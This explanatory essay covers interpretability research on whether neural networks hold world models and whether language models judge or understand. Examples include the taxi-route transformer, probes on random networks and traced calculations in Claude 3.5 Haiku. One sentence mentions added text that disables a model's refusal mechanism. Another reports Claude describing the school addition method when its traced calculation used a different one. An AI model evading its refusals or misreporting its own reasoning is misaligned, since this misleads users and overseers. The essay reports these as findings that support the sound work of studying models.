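A search can also find things that are not there. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, as though it could judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent responses in parts of its brain.

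A scan of this kind divides the head into about 130,000 small blocks, and the software tests each one separately. If noise alone passes the test one time in a thousand, about 130 blocks will appear active even when nothing is happening. Researchers can prevent this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests, but some had not. Bennett told Live Science (*Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*) that the study was aimed at this minority, so it is no reason to dismiss brain scans in general. Some bloggers still reported that the fish was thinking.

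Interpretability researchers have run comparable tests on neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A common method is to train a probe, a simple program that tries to predict something, such as whether a film review is favourable, from a network's internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared probes trained on the language model BERT with probes trained on 100 copies of it with random weights, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer.

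Correcting for the number of tests would not have removed this problem, because the probes on random networks really did beat chance. This is probably because traces of a word such as "dreadful" survive even random processing, so a probe can detect them even though the network has not worked out the review's tone. BERT may still do something with tone, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and the test may have been too weak to confirm it.

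In another experiment, the researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's internal activity as it read the places' names. The numbers with which the model first represents each word already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layer the difference between the two was far too large to be due to chance. The trained layers therefore seem to add some information about location, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Even so, predicting location this way shows only that the information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the model's answers changed.

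## A taxi-route model that seemed to have no map

Two teams studied the same neural network, trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, and reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether it contains a street map. The first team judged the network by the routes it produced. The second looked inside the network and altered what they found to see whether the routes changed.

### Judging the map by the routes

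Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They used records of real taxi rides to write out millions of routes, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "north-east". One set used the shortest routes, a second used the shortest routes after adjusting street lengths to simulate traffic, and a third used random walks. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in each set without giving them a map.

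The models produced valid routes between 96% and 99% of the time for pairs of places that had not come up in training. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues doubted that legal turns were good evidence of a map. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each a thousand rows high, in which the players fill the whole board. A program that picked columns at random, without any information about the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

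They therefore devised two harder tests. In the first, they took two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, and checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. In the second, they took routes that end in different situations and checked whether the model accepted the continuations that are possible in only one of them. In a separate test of detours, they sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving some way to reach the destination.

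| Test | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| A probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations after two routes to one place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Real differences between places that the model respects | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Differences drawn by the model that are real | 35% | 37% | 99% |
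| Valid rides with detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid rides with detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The model trained on random walks did much better than the others but still failed the first test half the time. Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by 6,400 of its rides. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a ride included a turn that no real street allowed. The map was a tangle, with streets labelled north-west that headed east and others that would have needed flyovers.

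To test whether the model had the right map and just made a few slips in writing out directions, the researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random, making errors as often as the model did. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the model's routes. The researchers concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

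Under the study's definition, a model recovers the map only if it accepts exactly the routes that the real streets allow. That is a claim about outputs, and it is correct. Other researchers have read the study as a claim about the models' internals. For example, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that such models often fail to encode the street network in their internal states. That conclusion follows only if a model with a faithful internal map would produce routes that fit the map.

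### Looking for a map inside

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas tested this premise in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), mainly by examining the trained random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues had released. The tangled map had come from this same model's rides, so the disagreement is not due to a difference in networks.

The model has 48 layers, and at each layer its internal state is a list of 1,600 numbers. For every intersection, the researchers averaged the states from when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections. They could then locate the taxi on new rides by finding which intersection's pattern best matched the model's state. At layer 18, this method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

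The researchers also looked for the streets a map would need. They passed each intersection's average internal state through the model's own final step, which turns internal states into probabilities for the next turn. This recovered exactly the right set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. They also trained probes to predict which intersection each possible turn would lead to, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections that weren't in their training data.

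To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers tried to move the taxi by editing the model's internal state. If the taxi was one block south of its destination, and so should go north, they would subtract the pattern for that corner and add the pattern for the corner one block west of the destination, where the right direction is east. In 93% of 200 such trials, the model gave the right direction for the new corner. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when they used patterns from random intersections.

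The researchers found another pattern, which they called a goal compass, that represented the direction of the destination. When they set it to a chosen direction, the taxi typically headed within about 18 degrees of that direction. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached the most distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%, though more than 99% of the turns were still legal. Removing a random pattern of the same size made almost no difference.

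The model's choice of turn therefore depends on where the taxi is and where it has to go. That arguably meets the minimal definition of judging which way to turn, though not the stricter ones.

### How a good map can produce bad routes

The model fits more than 4,500 intersections into a space with effectively about 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is. A driver with a perfect street map will make the same kind of error if she is mistaken about which corner she has reached. Many mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

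The signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This rarely happened in training. The typical destination was nine moves away in training, but 32 moves away on the rides used to draw the map. Only 5.4% of the positions on rides of that kind were in this range, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns. Repeated detours have a similar effect, because they keep sending the taxi away from its destination.

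This may also explain why the check with random errors was misleading. Changing one direction at random leaves the rest of the route correct, but a model that has the taxi's location wrong may keep giving directions from the wrong corner. The check made isolated errors an unlikely explanation, but it did not test for errors that affect later directions.

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the test with two routes to one place, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the model's internal state at the end of both routes matched the correct intersection. The failures arose later, on the way to the destination, so the test did not measure what it seemed to. When the researchers kept the routes the same and changed only the destination, 98% of pairs passed if the destination was at most four moves away, and 17% passed if it was more than 60 moves away.

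If losing the taxi's position causes the failures, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers added the pattern for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two-thirds of the failures. The share of rides completed with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which removed only about a quarter of the failures, and the score on the test with two routes rose from 52.4% to 69.1%, which removed about a third. More thorough edits just before an illegal turn worked better. Clearing away the competing patterns removed between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal turn, depending on the type of error. Mistaken position is clearly an important cause of the failures, but the evidence that it explains nearly all of them is weaker for detours than for ordinary rides.

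Other models support the distinction between having a map and locating the taxi on it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next item in a sequence. Beckmann and colleagues compared one of these, and a similar network trained in the ordinary way, with the larger random-walk model. The three maps were about equally good by most measures, but the two smaller networks lost the taxi's position at most about a third as often and completed 78% and 79% of rides with detours. They had also trained for longer, which may explain the difference.

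### Whether the reading method supplied the map

A sceptic might suspect that the map came from the researchers rather than the model. They knew the streets of Manhattan, sorted the model's states by the taxi's true position and then found that the states matched the streets. A flexible enough method can find structure that training did not produce, as with the probes on random networks.

One of the study's own controls shows that the suspicion is reasonable. A simple formula applied to the trained model's patterns for the intersections accounted for 99% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The same method accounted for 53% of the variation in latitude and 47% in longitude for a network with random weights, so about half of the apparent success needed no training.

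Other controls are more reassuring. When the researchers shuffled the answers that the street probes had to learn, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 0.03%. They also applied the same methods to the model trained on shortest routes with traffic, which has the same number of layers and an internal state of the same size. In that model, they could reliably locate the taxi at only 17% of intersections. If the map came from the methods themselves, they should have produced one for this model too.

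The editing experiments are the strongest reply, because editing a pattern that existed only in the researchers' analysis would not redirect the taxi. The researchers had picked the layer and edit strength that worked best in the 200 trials, which could have made the edit look more effective than it was. But in the full set of 24,877 trials, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested.

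The evidence that the model uses its knowledge of which street leads where is weaker. In one test, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a direction and checked which other pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. But in a smaller network, scores on this test fell during later training while the probes got better at predicting the next intersection. Beckmann and colleagues concluded that the test could miss streets a model had encoded, and preferred the probes. They may be right, but accurate predictions from a probe don't show that the model uses the encoded information.

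The first team's drawing also depended on a reading method. Their program had to connect every illegal turn to some real intersection, and it chose the one that let the rest of the ride continue longest. That rule may have caused some of the tangle. Similar tangles appeared with several settings of the program, so no single setting explains them, but the drawing can't be taken as a picture of anything inside the model.

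### What survives of the first study

The second study does not change the behavioural results. A model can predict legal turns almost perfectly and still produce routes that do not fit a single map, and a driver facing constant detours would be unwise to follow any of these models. But for the random-walk model, the study undermines the inference from incoherent routes to an incoherent internal map.

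For the other two models, that inference may lead to a true conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues found no comparably faithful map in either, although both contained a working goal compass. This is some evidence that they have no such map, but the search may have missed one. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route model, comparing states with averages located the taxi 54% of the time, while a trained probe located it 92% of the time. But another kind of probe did badly on both models at intersections it had not been trained on, as one would expect if they lacked a general map.

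### Four ways to fail with a sound mechanism

Queloz and Beckmann, who helped write the second study, drew a wider lesson from it in a philosophical paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They argue that a network can contain what they call sound circuitry and still give a wrong answer. Such circuitry consists, roughly, of parts whose states and connections mirror the relevant features of a subject closely enough to give reliable answers, provided that the network applies them correctly and they control the output. They describe four ways in which such a mechanism can fail to show in the network's answers.

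The mechanism may never switch on. For example, a language model that normally refuses dangerous requests may comply if somebody adds text that keeps its refusal mechanism off. The network may instead apply the mechanism to the wrong case, as the taxi model does when it uses a good map to plot a route from the wrong corner.

A sound mechanism can also be active and correctly applied but outweighed by others. Researchers found one in a language model that assessed whether arguments were logically valid. Mechanisms that responded to whether the statements were plausible sometimes outweighed it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions. In another study, on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

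Finally, the network may not have enough computation to work out the answer. A model that has to answer immediately may fail a question it can answer when allowed to write out intermediate steps.

Queloz and Beckmann rightly conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks a sound mechanism. But a wrong answer is still some evidence that the mechanism is missing if models without one fail more often than models with one.

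Someone could also use the four possibilities to excuse every failure, much as von Osten excused Hans's failures by saying that Hans had lost respect for his questioner. Unlike his excuse, these possibilities can be tested. If a mechanism was inactive, switching it on should improve the answers, and if other mechanisms outweighed it, strengthening it should. Blaming a failure on one of these causes without trying the remedy is not much better than von Osten's excuse.

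Success can mislead in a similar way. Queloz and Beckmann describe a network that reliably classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It relied partly on the names of actors who had appeared mostly in one kind of review, and changing the name often reversed the classification.

### The localisation fallacy

Researchers can make the same mistake even when they look inside a model. Suppose they find a sound circuit that the model uses for some diagnoses, and later see that it is inactive for other patients. They might reason as follows.

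1. In some cases, the model performs the task by using this sound circuit.
2. In other cases, it does not use this circuit.
3. So in those other cases, no sound circuit produces its answers.
4. So in those cases the model does not understand what it is doing, and perhaps it never does.

Queloz and Beckmann call this the localisation fallacy. The third step needs another linking premise, that no other sound circuit could produce the answers. There is evidence against this premise as a general rule.

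The best evidence they cite comes from a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that could still perform a task with all the other connections blocked. They repeated the search twenty times, with a penalty for using the same connections again. If only one circuit could do the task, the searches should have kept finding it. Instead, the researchers found several circuits that had little in common. Three connections had at first seemed essential, but when the researchers excluded any one of them, they found another route through the rest of the network.

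An earlier finding about GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. The correct way to complete "John and Mary went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Certain components of GPT-2 copy that name into the answer, and if researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers make up for the loss.

These experiments show that a network can have several ways of doing one task. It may not use all of them when it is intact, since a circuit that works when researchers block everything else may contribute little otherwise. One of them might also rely on an unsound shortcut, like the actors' names. An inactive circuit is therefore a reason to check the model's answer more carefully, especially if that circuit produced all the answers known to be reliable.

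Queloz and Beckmann also warn against assuming that a crude method cannot be part of a sound one. One process might estimate that a sum is close to 92, and another might find only that it ends in 5. Neither process can add on its own, but together they give 95. A researcher who found only the first process would have described part of the mechanism correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that the network was only guessing.

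## Whether large language models judge

The taxi model had one narrow task, and researchers could check its answers against a real map. Large language models answer questions about almost anything, and people now ask them for verdicts, such as whether a news site is trustworthy or what is wrong with a patient. Critics argue that these verdicts only look like judgements, citing experiments on the models' answers and an account of how the models work.

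### Rating news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to classify news outlets as reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with NewsGuard's ratings, for which staff assess outlets on matters such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership. The researchers downloaded the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets, reduced them to text and gave them to the models one at a time. NewsGuard rated 1,188 outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The prompt did not define "reliable" or give examples.

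The models correctly labelled between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on the reliable ones, and the two weakest, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, labelled 32% and 35% of them unreliable. The researchers also compared the models' labels for 916 outlets with ratings from a second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models often matched more than 90% of its high and low credibility ratings, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable. Those labels are hard to count as mistakes, because the models could only choose between "reliable" and "unreliable".

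The models also wrongly rejected reliable outlets more often if the outlets leaned to the right. The researchers suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training texts, so the models may penalise honest outlets that use some of the same vocabulary. If so, their verdicts depended partly on words that have no bearing on whether an outlet is reliable.

Loru and colleagues also gave the models only an outlet's web address, without its homepage. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77. The homepage therefore contributed little, and the researchers suspect that the models relied mostly on associations from their training.

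But an experienced editor could also say whether a famous newspaper is reliable without looking at today's front page, because she knows its record, which is better evidence than one day's headlines. The models may have been using similar knowledge, or they may only have been repeating published ratings. To find out, researchers could ask the models to rate invented outlets, or put one outlet's name on another's homepage and see whether the rating depends on the name or the content.

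All six models came out between May 2024 and April 2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, so the figures may not hold for models in use today.

Another experiment had fifty volunteers in Rome and a set of programs built on Gemini 2.0 Flash judge news outlets by the same steps. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict on its reliability. On 27 Italian outlets, the programs identified every unreliable outlet but also labelled many reliable ones unreliable. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first, but the programs usually put openness about ownership in their top three, while the volunteers often put it last and cared more about professional writing and manipulative language.

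Loru and colleagues say that the volunteers' emphasis on accuracy "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", whereas the models' emphasis seems to come from associations between words. The experiment does not establish this difference, because nobody observed either process and both groups gave the same answer. From the results alone, the volunteers seem more likely than the models to have relied on appearances.

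The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings, such as "local news" for reliable outlets and "deep state" for unreliable ones. The keywords are weak evidence of what caused the ratings, much as the shoppers' explanations were weak evidence of why they chose their stockings. The experiments show that models can agree with experts while partly relying on the wrong things, but not how much of the agreement came from weighing the right ones.

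### Seven contrasts with human judgement

Quattrociocchi, who had also worked on the news study, makes a more general argument with Capraro and Perc in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. They compare this to a random walk on a network whose points are tokens, where the model has learned how likely each path is. On this view, what looks like a conclusion is only the place where the walk stops. They also divide human judgement into seven stages and find a contrast with language models at each.

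| Contrast | People, on this account | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation as something meaningful | Cut text into tokens mechanically |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitions about objects and minds, and learned concepts | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
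| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on surface correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Cannot monitor uncertainty and must always answer |
| Value | Commit themselves, with something at stake | Predict text, with nothing at stake |

On this view, a human judgement is a "world-directed, value-infused commitment" that combines causal understanding, emotion, identity and moral purpose. A model's accuracy therefore makes no difference to whether it judges. The three writers use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces weighing evidence, so that people feel they know something that nobody has judged.

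The list mixes features that judging might well require, such as some grasp of causes, with features that often accompany it in people. A chick sexer judges whether a chick is male or female without expressing her identity or a moral purpose. Requiring all seven features would exclude much ordinary human judging. If only some are required, anyone arguing that models do not judge has to show that models lack those.

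The contrast about parsing is also weak because we can infer very little about a system's later stages from a first stage without meaning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that cutting text into tokens might split "therapist" into "the rapist", a mistake no listener would make. But human hearing also begins mechanically, with cells in the inner ear that respond to vibrations of particular frequencies and don't understand speech.

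Other contrasts are claims about what goes on inside a model, which researchers can test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that nothing in the process separates true continuations from false ones. An essay in Scientific American similarly says that a model cannot represent truth and so cannot do what judgement is for. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a 2024 experiment that counts against these claims. Researchers recorded the internal activity of a small model, Llama-3-8B, while it processed true and false statements, and trained a simple classifier on the recordings to tell true statements from false ones. It correctly classified 94% of new statements that were clearly true or clearly false.

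Keller and Eisenmann conclude that the model works out whether a statement is true even when it goes on to give a false answer. That may be too strong, because the model may not use the information the classifier found, and the classifier may have detected some other difference between true and false statements, such as how familiar they are. Still, something inside the model distinguished most true statements from false ones, and describing the model as a random walk gave no reason to expect that.

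### Excluding judgement without knowing the details

The paper that denies judgement to language models also says that the internal procedures by which they reach verdicts "remain only partially understood". These claims can both be true, because we can sometimes know enough about a process to rule out judgement without understanding all of it. If a council settles a planning dispute by tossing a coin, nobody can follow the coin's tumbling in detail, but we know that the merits of the application do not affect it, so the coin is not judging them.

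The description "it predicts the next token" does not by itself settle whether a large language model can judge. It covers what goes into the model, what comes out and what the original training rewarded, but not how the model calculates the probabilities. A network that gives "95" a high probability after "36 + 59 =" may have memorised the answer or may have added the numbers, and both count as predicting the next token. Anyone who infers from the description alone that the network cannot add commits the re-description fallacy.

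The comparison with a random walk also leaves out how the network arrives at its probabilities. As with Block's table of conversations, there are far too many possible texts for a network to store a separate list of probabilities for each, so it has to calculate them from the text by some procedure. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) make a related objection in *Beyond Epistemia*, that each probability depends on the whole context, as processed by many layers, and not on a fixed link between one word and the next. This does not show that the procedure is a good one, since it may still consist largely of shortcuts.

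Some critics argue that the training objective of large language models is too simple to produce anything as complicated as thought. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution's objectives, survival and reproduction, are just as simple, yet they have led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison shows that simple objectives can produce complicated processes, but researchers still have to investigate whether training has produced a particular one.

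"It only predicts the next token" is also an incomplete description of the products people use. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers train most models further, on instructions and people's preferences, which changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Developers may then connect the model to databases and other tools, whose results become part of its next input. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that further training only adjusts statistical tendencies and gives a model no values or desires. They may be right, but their point is about motivation and does not show whether the model's answers depend on the evidence.

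We can therefore rule out judgement without knowing the details of how a system works, but what Quattrociocchi and colleagues know about next-token prediction is enough only if judging requires things like emotions and personal stakes. If those are necessary and models lack them, nothing researchers find inside a model could change the conclusion. If judging only means weighing what bears on a question, we need the details to tell whether a model does it.

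### Tracing a diagnosis

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published some of those details for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from late 2024. Queloz and Beckmann describe one of the researchers' examples. The prompt was about a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine.

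Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. The model might have reached them by learning which words tend to appear near "visual disturbances" in medical texts. Or it might have inferred the disease from the symptoms it was given, and then inferred other symptoms from the disease.

To find out which, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the first one's calculations using units, called features, that mostly stand for one recognisable concept each. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to activating later ones, and removed minor connections until they had a diagram that a person could read. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other signs. The symptoms also activated features for a rival explanation, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

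The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia feature. The model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival explanation.

Suppressing a feature for preeclampsia changed the model's next question, much as ruling out the disease might change a doctor's. If the model had gone straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", the suppression should have made little difference. The change is therefore better evidence than a correct answer would be. On the minimal definition, the model appears to have weighed two hypotheses.

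The experiment also used only one prompt. The diagram only approximates what the model did, and the researchers put whatever they could not interpret into "error" terms. "The preeclampsia feature" is their label for a group of related features. A critic could add that going from symptoms to a disease, and from the disease to more symptoms, is only two associations in a row and may involve no grasp of causes. The experiment does not rule this out. Researchers could test it by asking the model what would happen to the headache if treatment lowered the woman's blood pressure, and checking whether the same features affected the answer.

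### Two crude methods that make a good one

The Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the earlier example of two crude processes working together. One uses stored associations to estimate the sum at about 92, and the other finds that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

A researcher who found the rough estimate first might reason like this.

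1. The model's answers depend partly on a crude rule of thumb.
2. That rule alone would often give wrong answers.
3. So no sound mechanism produces the answers.
4. So the answers do not show that the model understands addition.

Queloz and Beckmann call this the heuristic exclusion fallacy (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). The third step is mistaken because it treats the rule of thumb as an alternative to a sound mechanism, when it may be part of one. In the addition example, the first two steps are true, yet the two methods together give the right answer.

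Whether combining the estimate with the last digit gives the right sum depends on how far off the estimate can be. If the estimate is always within four of the true sum, the nearest number with the correct last digit will always be right. But if the estimate for 36 + 59 had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85. Showing that the model adds reliably therefore requires testing it on many sums or measuring how far off its estimates are, and exposing the fallacy does neither.

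The same reasoning often works well for people. Suppose a teacher discovers that a boy adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less". She has good reason to doubt that he understands the problems, and she can check by asking him how many apples Ann has if Tom has five, which is three more than Ann. If he says eight, nothing else in his thinking has corrected the rule. In the model, another part of the network corrects it.

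When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. The traced calculation showed no sign of this method. Its explanation, like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, was plausible but did not match the cause. This is a reason to distrust the model's accounts of itself, but little reason to think that it cannot add. It does matter, though, to anyone who holds that a judge must be able to give her actual reasons.

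Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a more general method. Queloz and Beckmann report that it uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it treats June as 6, calculates 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. Researchers had expected it to use a separate method for each kind of cycle. A procedure that works across such different questions is hard to explain as a collection of remembered answers.

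### Shortcuts and broken rhymes

Researchers have also looked inside models and found that correct answers came from poor methods. The film review study mentioned earlier used GPT-2, a model from 2019. Queloz and Beckmann explain that some of the model's components used an actor's name to push the verdict one way before it had finished processing the review.

An actor's name is weak evidence of whether a review is favourable. Someone who has not yet read the review might reasonably guess that it is unfavourable if the star usually makes bad films. But once she has read that the film is a delight, the name should hardly matter. GPT-2 gave the name far too much weight, since its verdict often reversed when researchers changed only the name. Similarly, a news outlet's reputation is a good starting point, but relying on it becomes a fault when it outweighs better evidence on the page.

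A model can also fail by stating a rule correctly but not following it. In 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then asked it to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", and it ended the third line with "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

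They called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake village fronts that a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann object that the model had more than a front, because it could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake. They add that the model's answers alone cannot show whether it lacked a mechanism for applying the rule or had one that failed to control the result.

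Either way, the example shows that asking for an explanation, a common way of testing people, is less reliable for predicting what a model will do. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a bad rhyme can nearly always avoid writing one as obvious as this. The same problem affects the news experiment. The programs chose sensible criteria before they had read any of an outlet's pages, which does not show that they went on to apply them.

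Failures can be misleading too. In one test of whether people can track what others believe, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has not looked inside, so she should expect chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, passed this test. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag in the story transparent, and the model often failed to recognise that the woman would know what was in it. He concluded that such models probably cannot represent other people's beliefs.

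In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when they told the model what the change implied, for instance that someone can see what is in a transparent bag. This suggests that the model often had trouble making that inference rather than reasoning about beliefs. But telling a model that the woman can see the popcorn also brings it much closer to the answer, so the result is not decisive.

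### Replies and newer evidence

Cabitza and Colombo reply to the argument from seven contrasts. They accept that people may mistake fluent language for knowledge, but they think the argument makes the wrong comparison. The person in it has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that correct her mistakes, while the model is considered without the search tools, users and organisations that surround it in practice. People also reason from mere correlations and are confident when they should not be, and much of their reliability comes from written records, repeated experiments and critical review.

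They attribute understanding and responsibility to the whole practice in which people use a model, check its output and answer for the result, and they do not conclude that models judge. Astronomers learn from a telescope, which does not itself see, because they know how to control and check what it shows. They would therefore ask which task people have handed to the model and who verifies the outcome. For the news ratings, it would matter a great deal whether an editor used the model to decide which sites to examine or a platform hid every site the model rejected.

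This is useful advice about relying on models, but it largely doesn't answer the original question. Comparing a model to a telescope assumes that the model does no judging of its own. If a group of doctors and a program reach a diagnosis together, we can still ask what the program did.

Keller and Eisenmann think it is premature to dismiss the possibility that models understand. They object to treating mental abilities as all or nothing, since people have them to different degrees and failing some tasks does not show a complete lack of ability. That is fair, but an ability shown on some tasks also may not extend to others. They note that language models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Its problems are new each year, so a model could not simply have stored the solutions. "It only repeats its training data" is therefore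 a poor explanation, at least for mathematics, but the result is not evidence about emotions or stakes.

Lin takes a position between the two sides by separating competence at a task from agency. He argues that people who say models think like humans wrongly infer agency from competence, while people who say models understand nothing wrongly infer incompetence from the lack of a human-like mind. He regards models as simulators of discourse and task performance.

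According to the essay in Scientific American, a simulation is not the thing it simulates. That is true of a flood, since a simulated flood gets nothing wet, but a program that simulates someone doing a sum produces the actual total. Calling what a language model does a simulation therefore doesn't settle whether it judges, because judging could be more like flooding or more like adding, depending on what judging is.

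Most of the evidence about models' internal workings comes from fairly small and old models, as Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge. They argue that if a small model can form a sound mechanism, a larger one should be able to, and they cite research suggesting that larger models tend to generalise better. They also admit that a model able to form such a mechanism may not actually form and use it, and that the largest models are too complicated for anyone to reverse-engineer in full. They report that the documents many developers publish with new models increasingly include experiments in which altering an internal feature changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

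A 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues looked at models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that this reasoning consists of a small number of moves, such as planning, checking and going back to try something else. The model already had the internal activity that goes with each move before it was trained in reasoning. When the researchers used a simple program to choose the next move and nudge the original model's activity towards it, that model closed most of the gap in performance with the trained one.

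The study is some evidence against the claim that language models have no way to monitor their errors. Nudging a model towards moves such as writing "let me check" improved its performance, which we would not expect if those words were only a turn of phrase. But the improvement came from the whole set of moves, so the study does not show how much the checking contributed. Nor does it show that a model can judge when to withhold an answer.

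### What each definition requires

The two sides disagree about facts and about what judging requires. For Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a judge is someone in the world who understands causes, can tell when she is unsure, and has goals and something to lose. They say that a larger model would still lack these things, so better answers would not be evidence of judgement. By this definition, neither a thermostat nor a language model that gives excellent diagnoses is a judge.

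Queloz and Beckmann define understanding rather than judgement. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if a sound mechanism, correctly applied, controls the answer. This doesn't require emotions or stakes. A model could therefore understand one question and not the next, and people could find out which questions it understands by examining it.

By the minimal definition, a system judges when its answer depends on what bears on the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have met this definition in the diagnosis example, while GPT-2 failed to meet it on reviews where the actor's name decided the verdict. The news ratings are a mixed case, because the models evidently had some relevant information but also rated outlets lower because of their politics.

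Queloz and Beckmann give a practical reason for preferring a definition that distinguishes between such cases. If a doctor asks a model about a puzzling patient, it doesn't help her to be told that the model only matches patterns, because that would be true whether its diagnosis was good or ridiculous. She needs to know whether the patterns correspond to the causes and symptoms of the disease or just to the phrases in the notes. They argue that in drawing this distinction, she reintroduces the idea of understanding under another name.

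Defenders of the stricter definition could accept the doctor's distinction between better and worse pattern-matching and still deny that the better kind is judgement. They reserve that word for someone who can be held to account, and no model can take responsibility for a patient. That is a good reason for the doctor to make the final decision herself, but she would still have to find out whether the model based its diagnosis of preeclampsia on the patient's symptoms or on a stray phrase in the referral letter.
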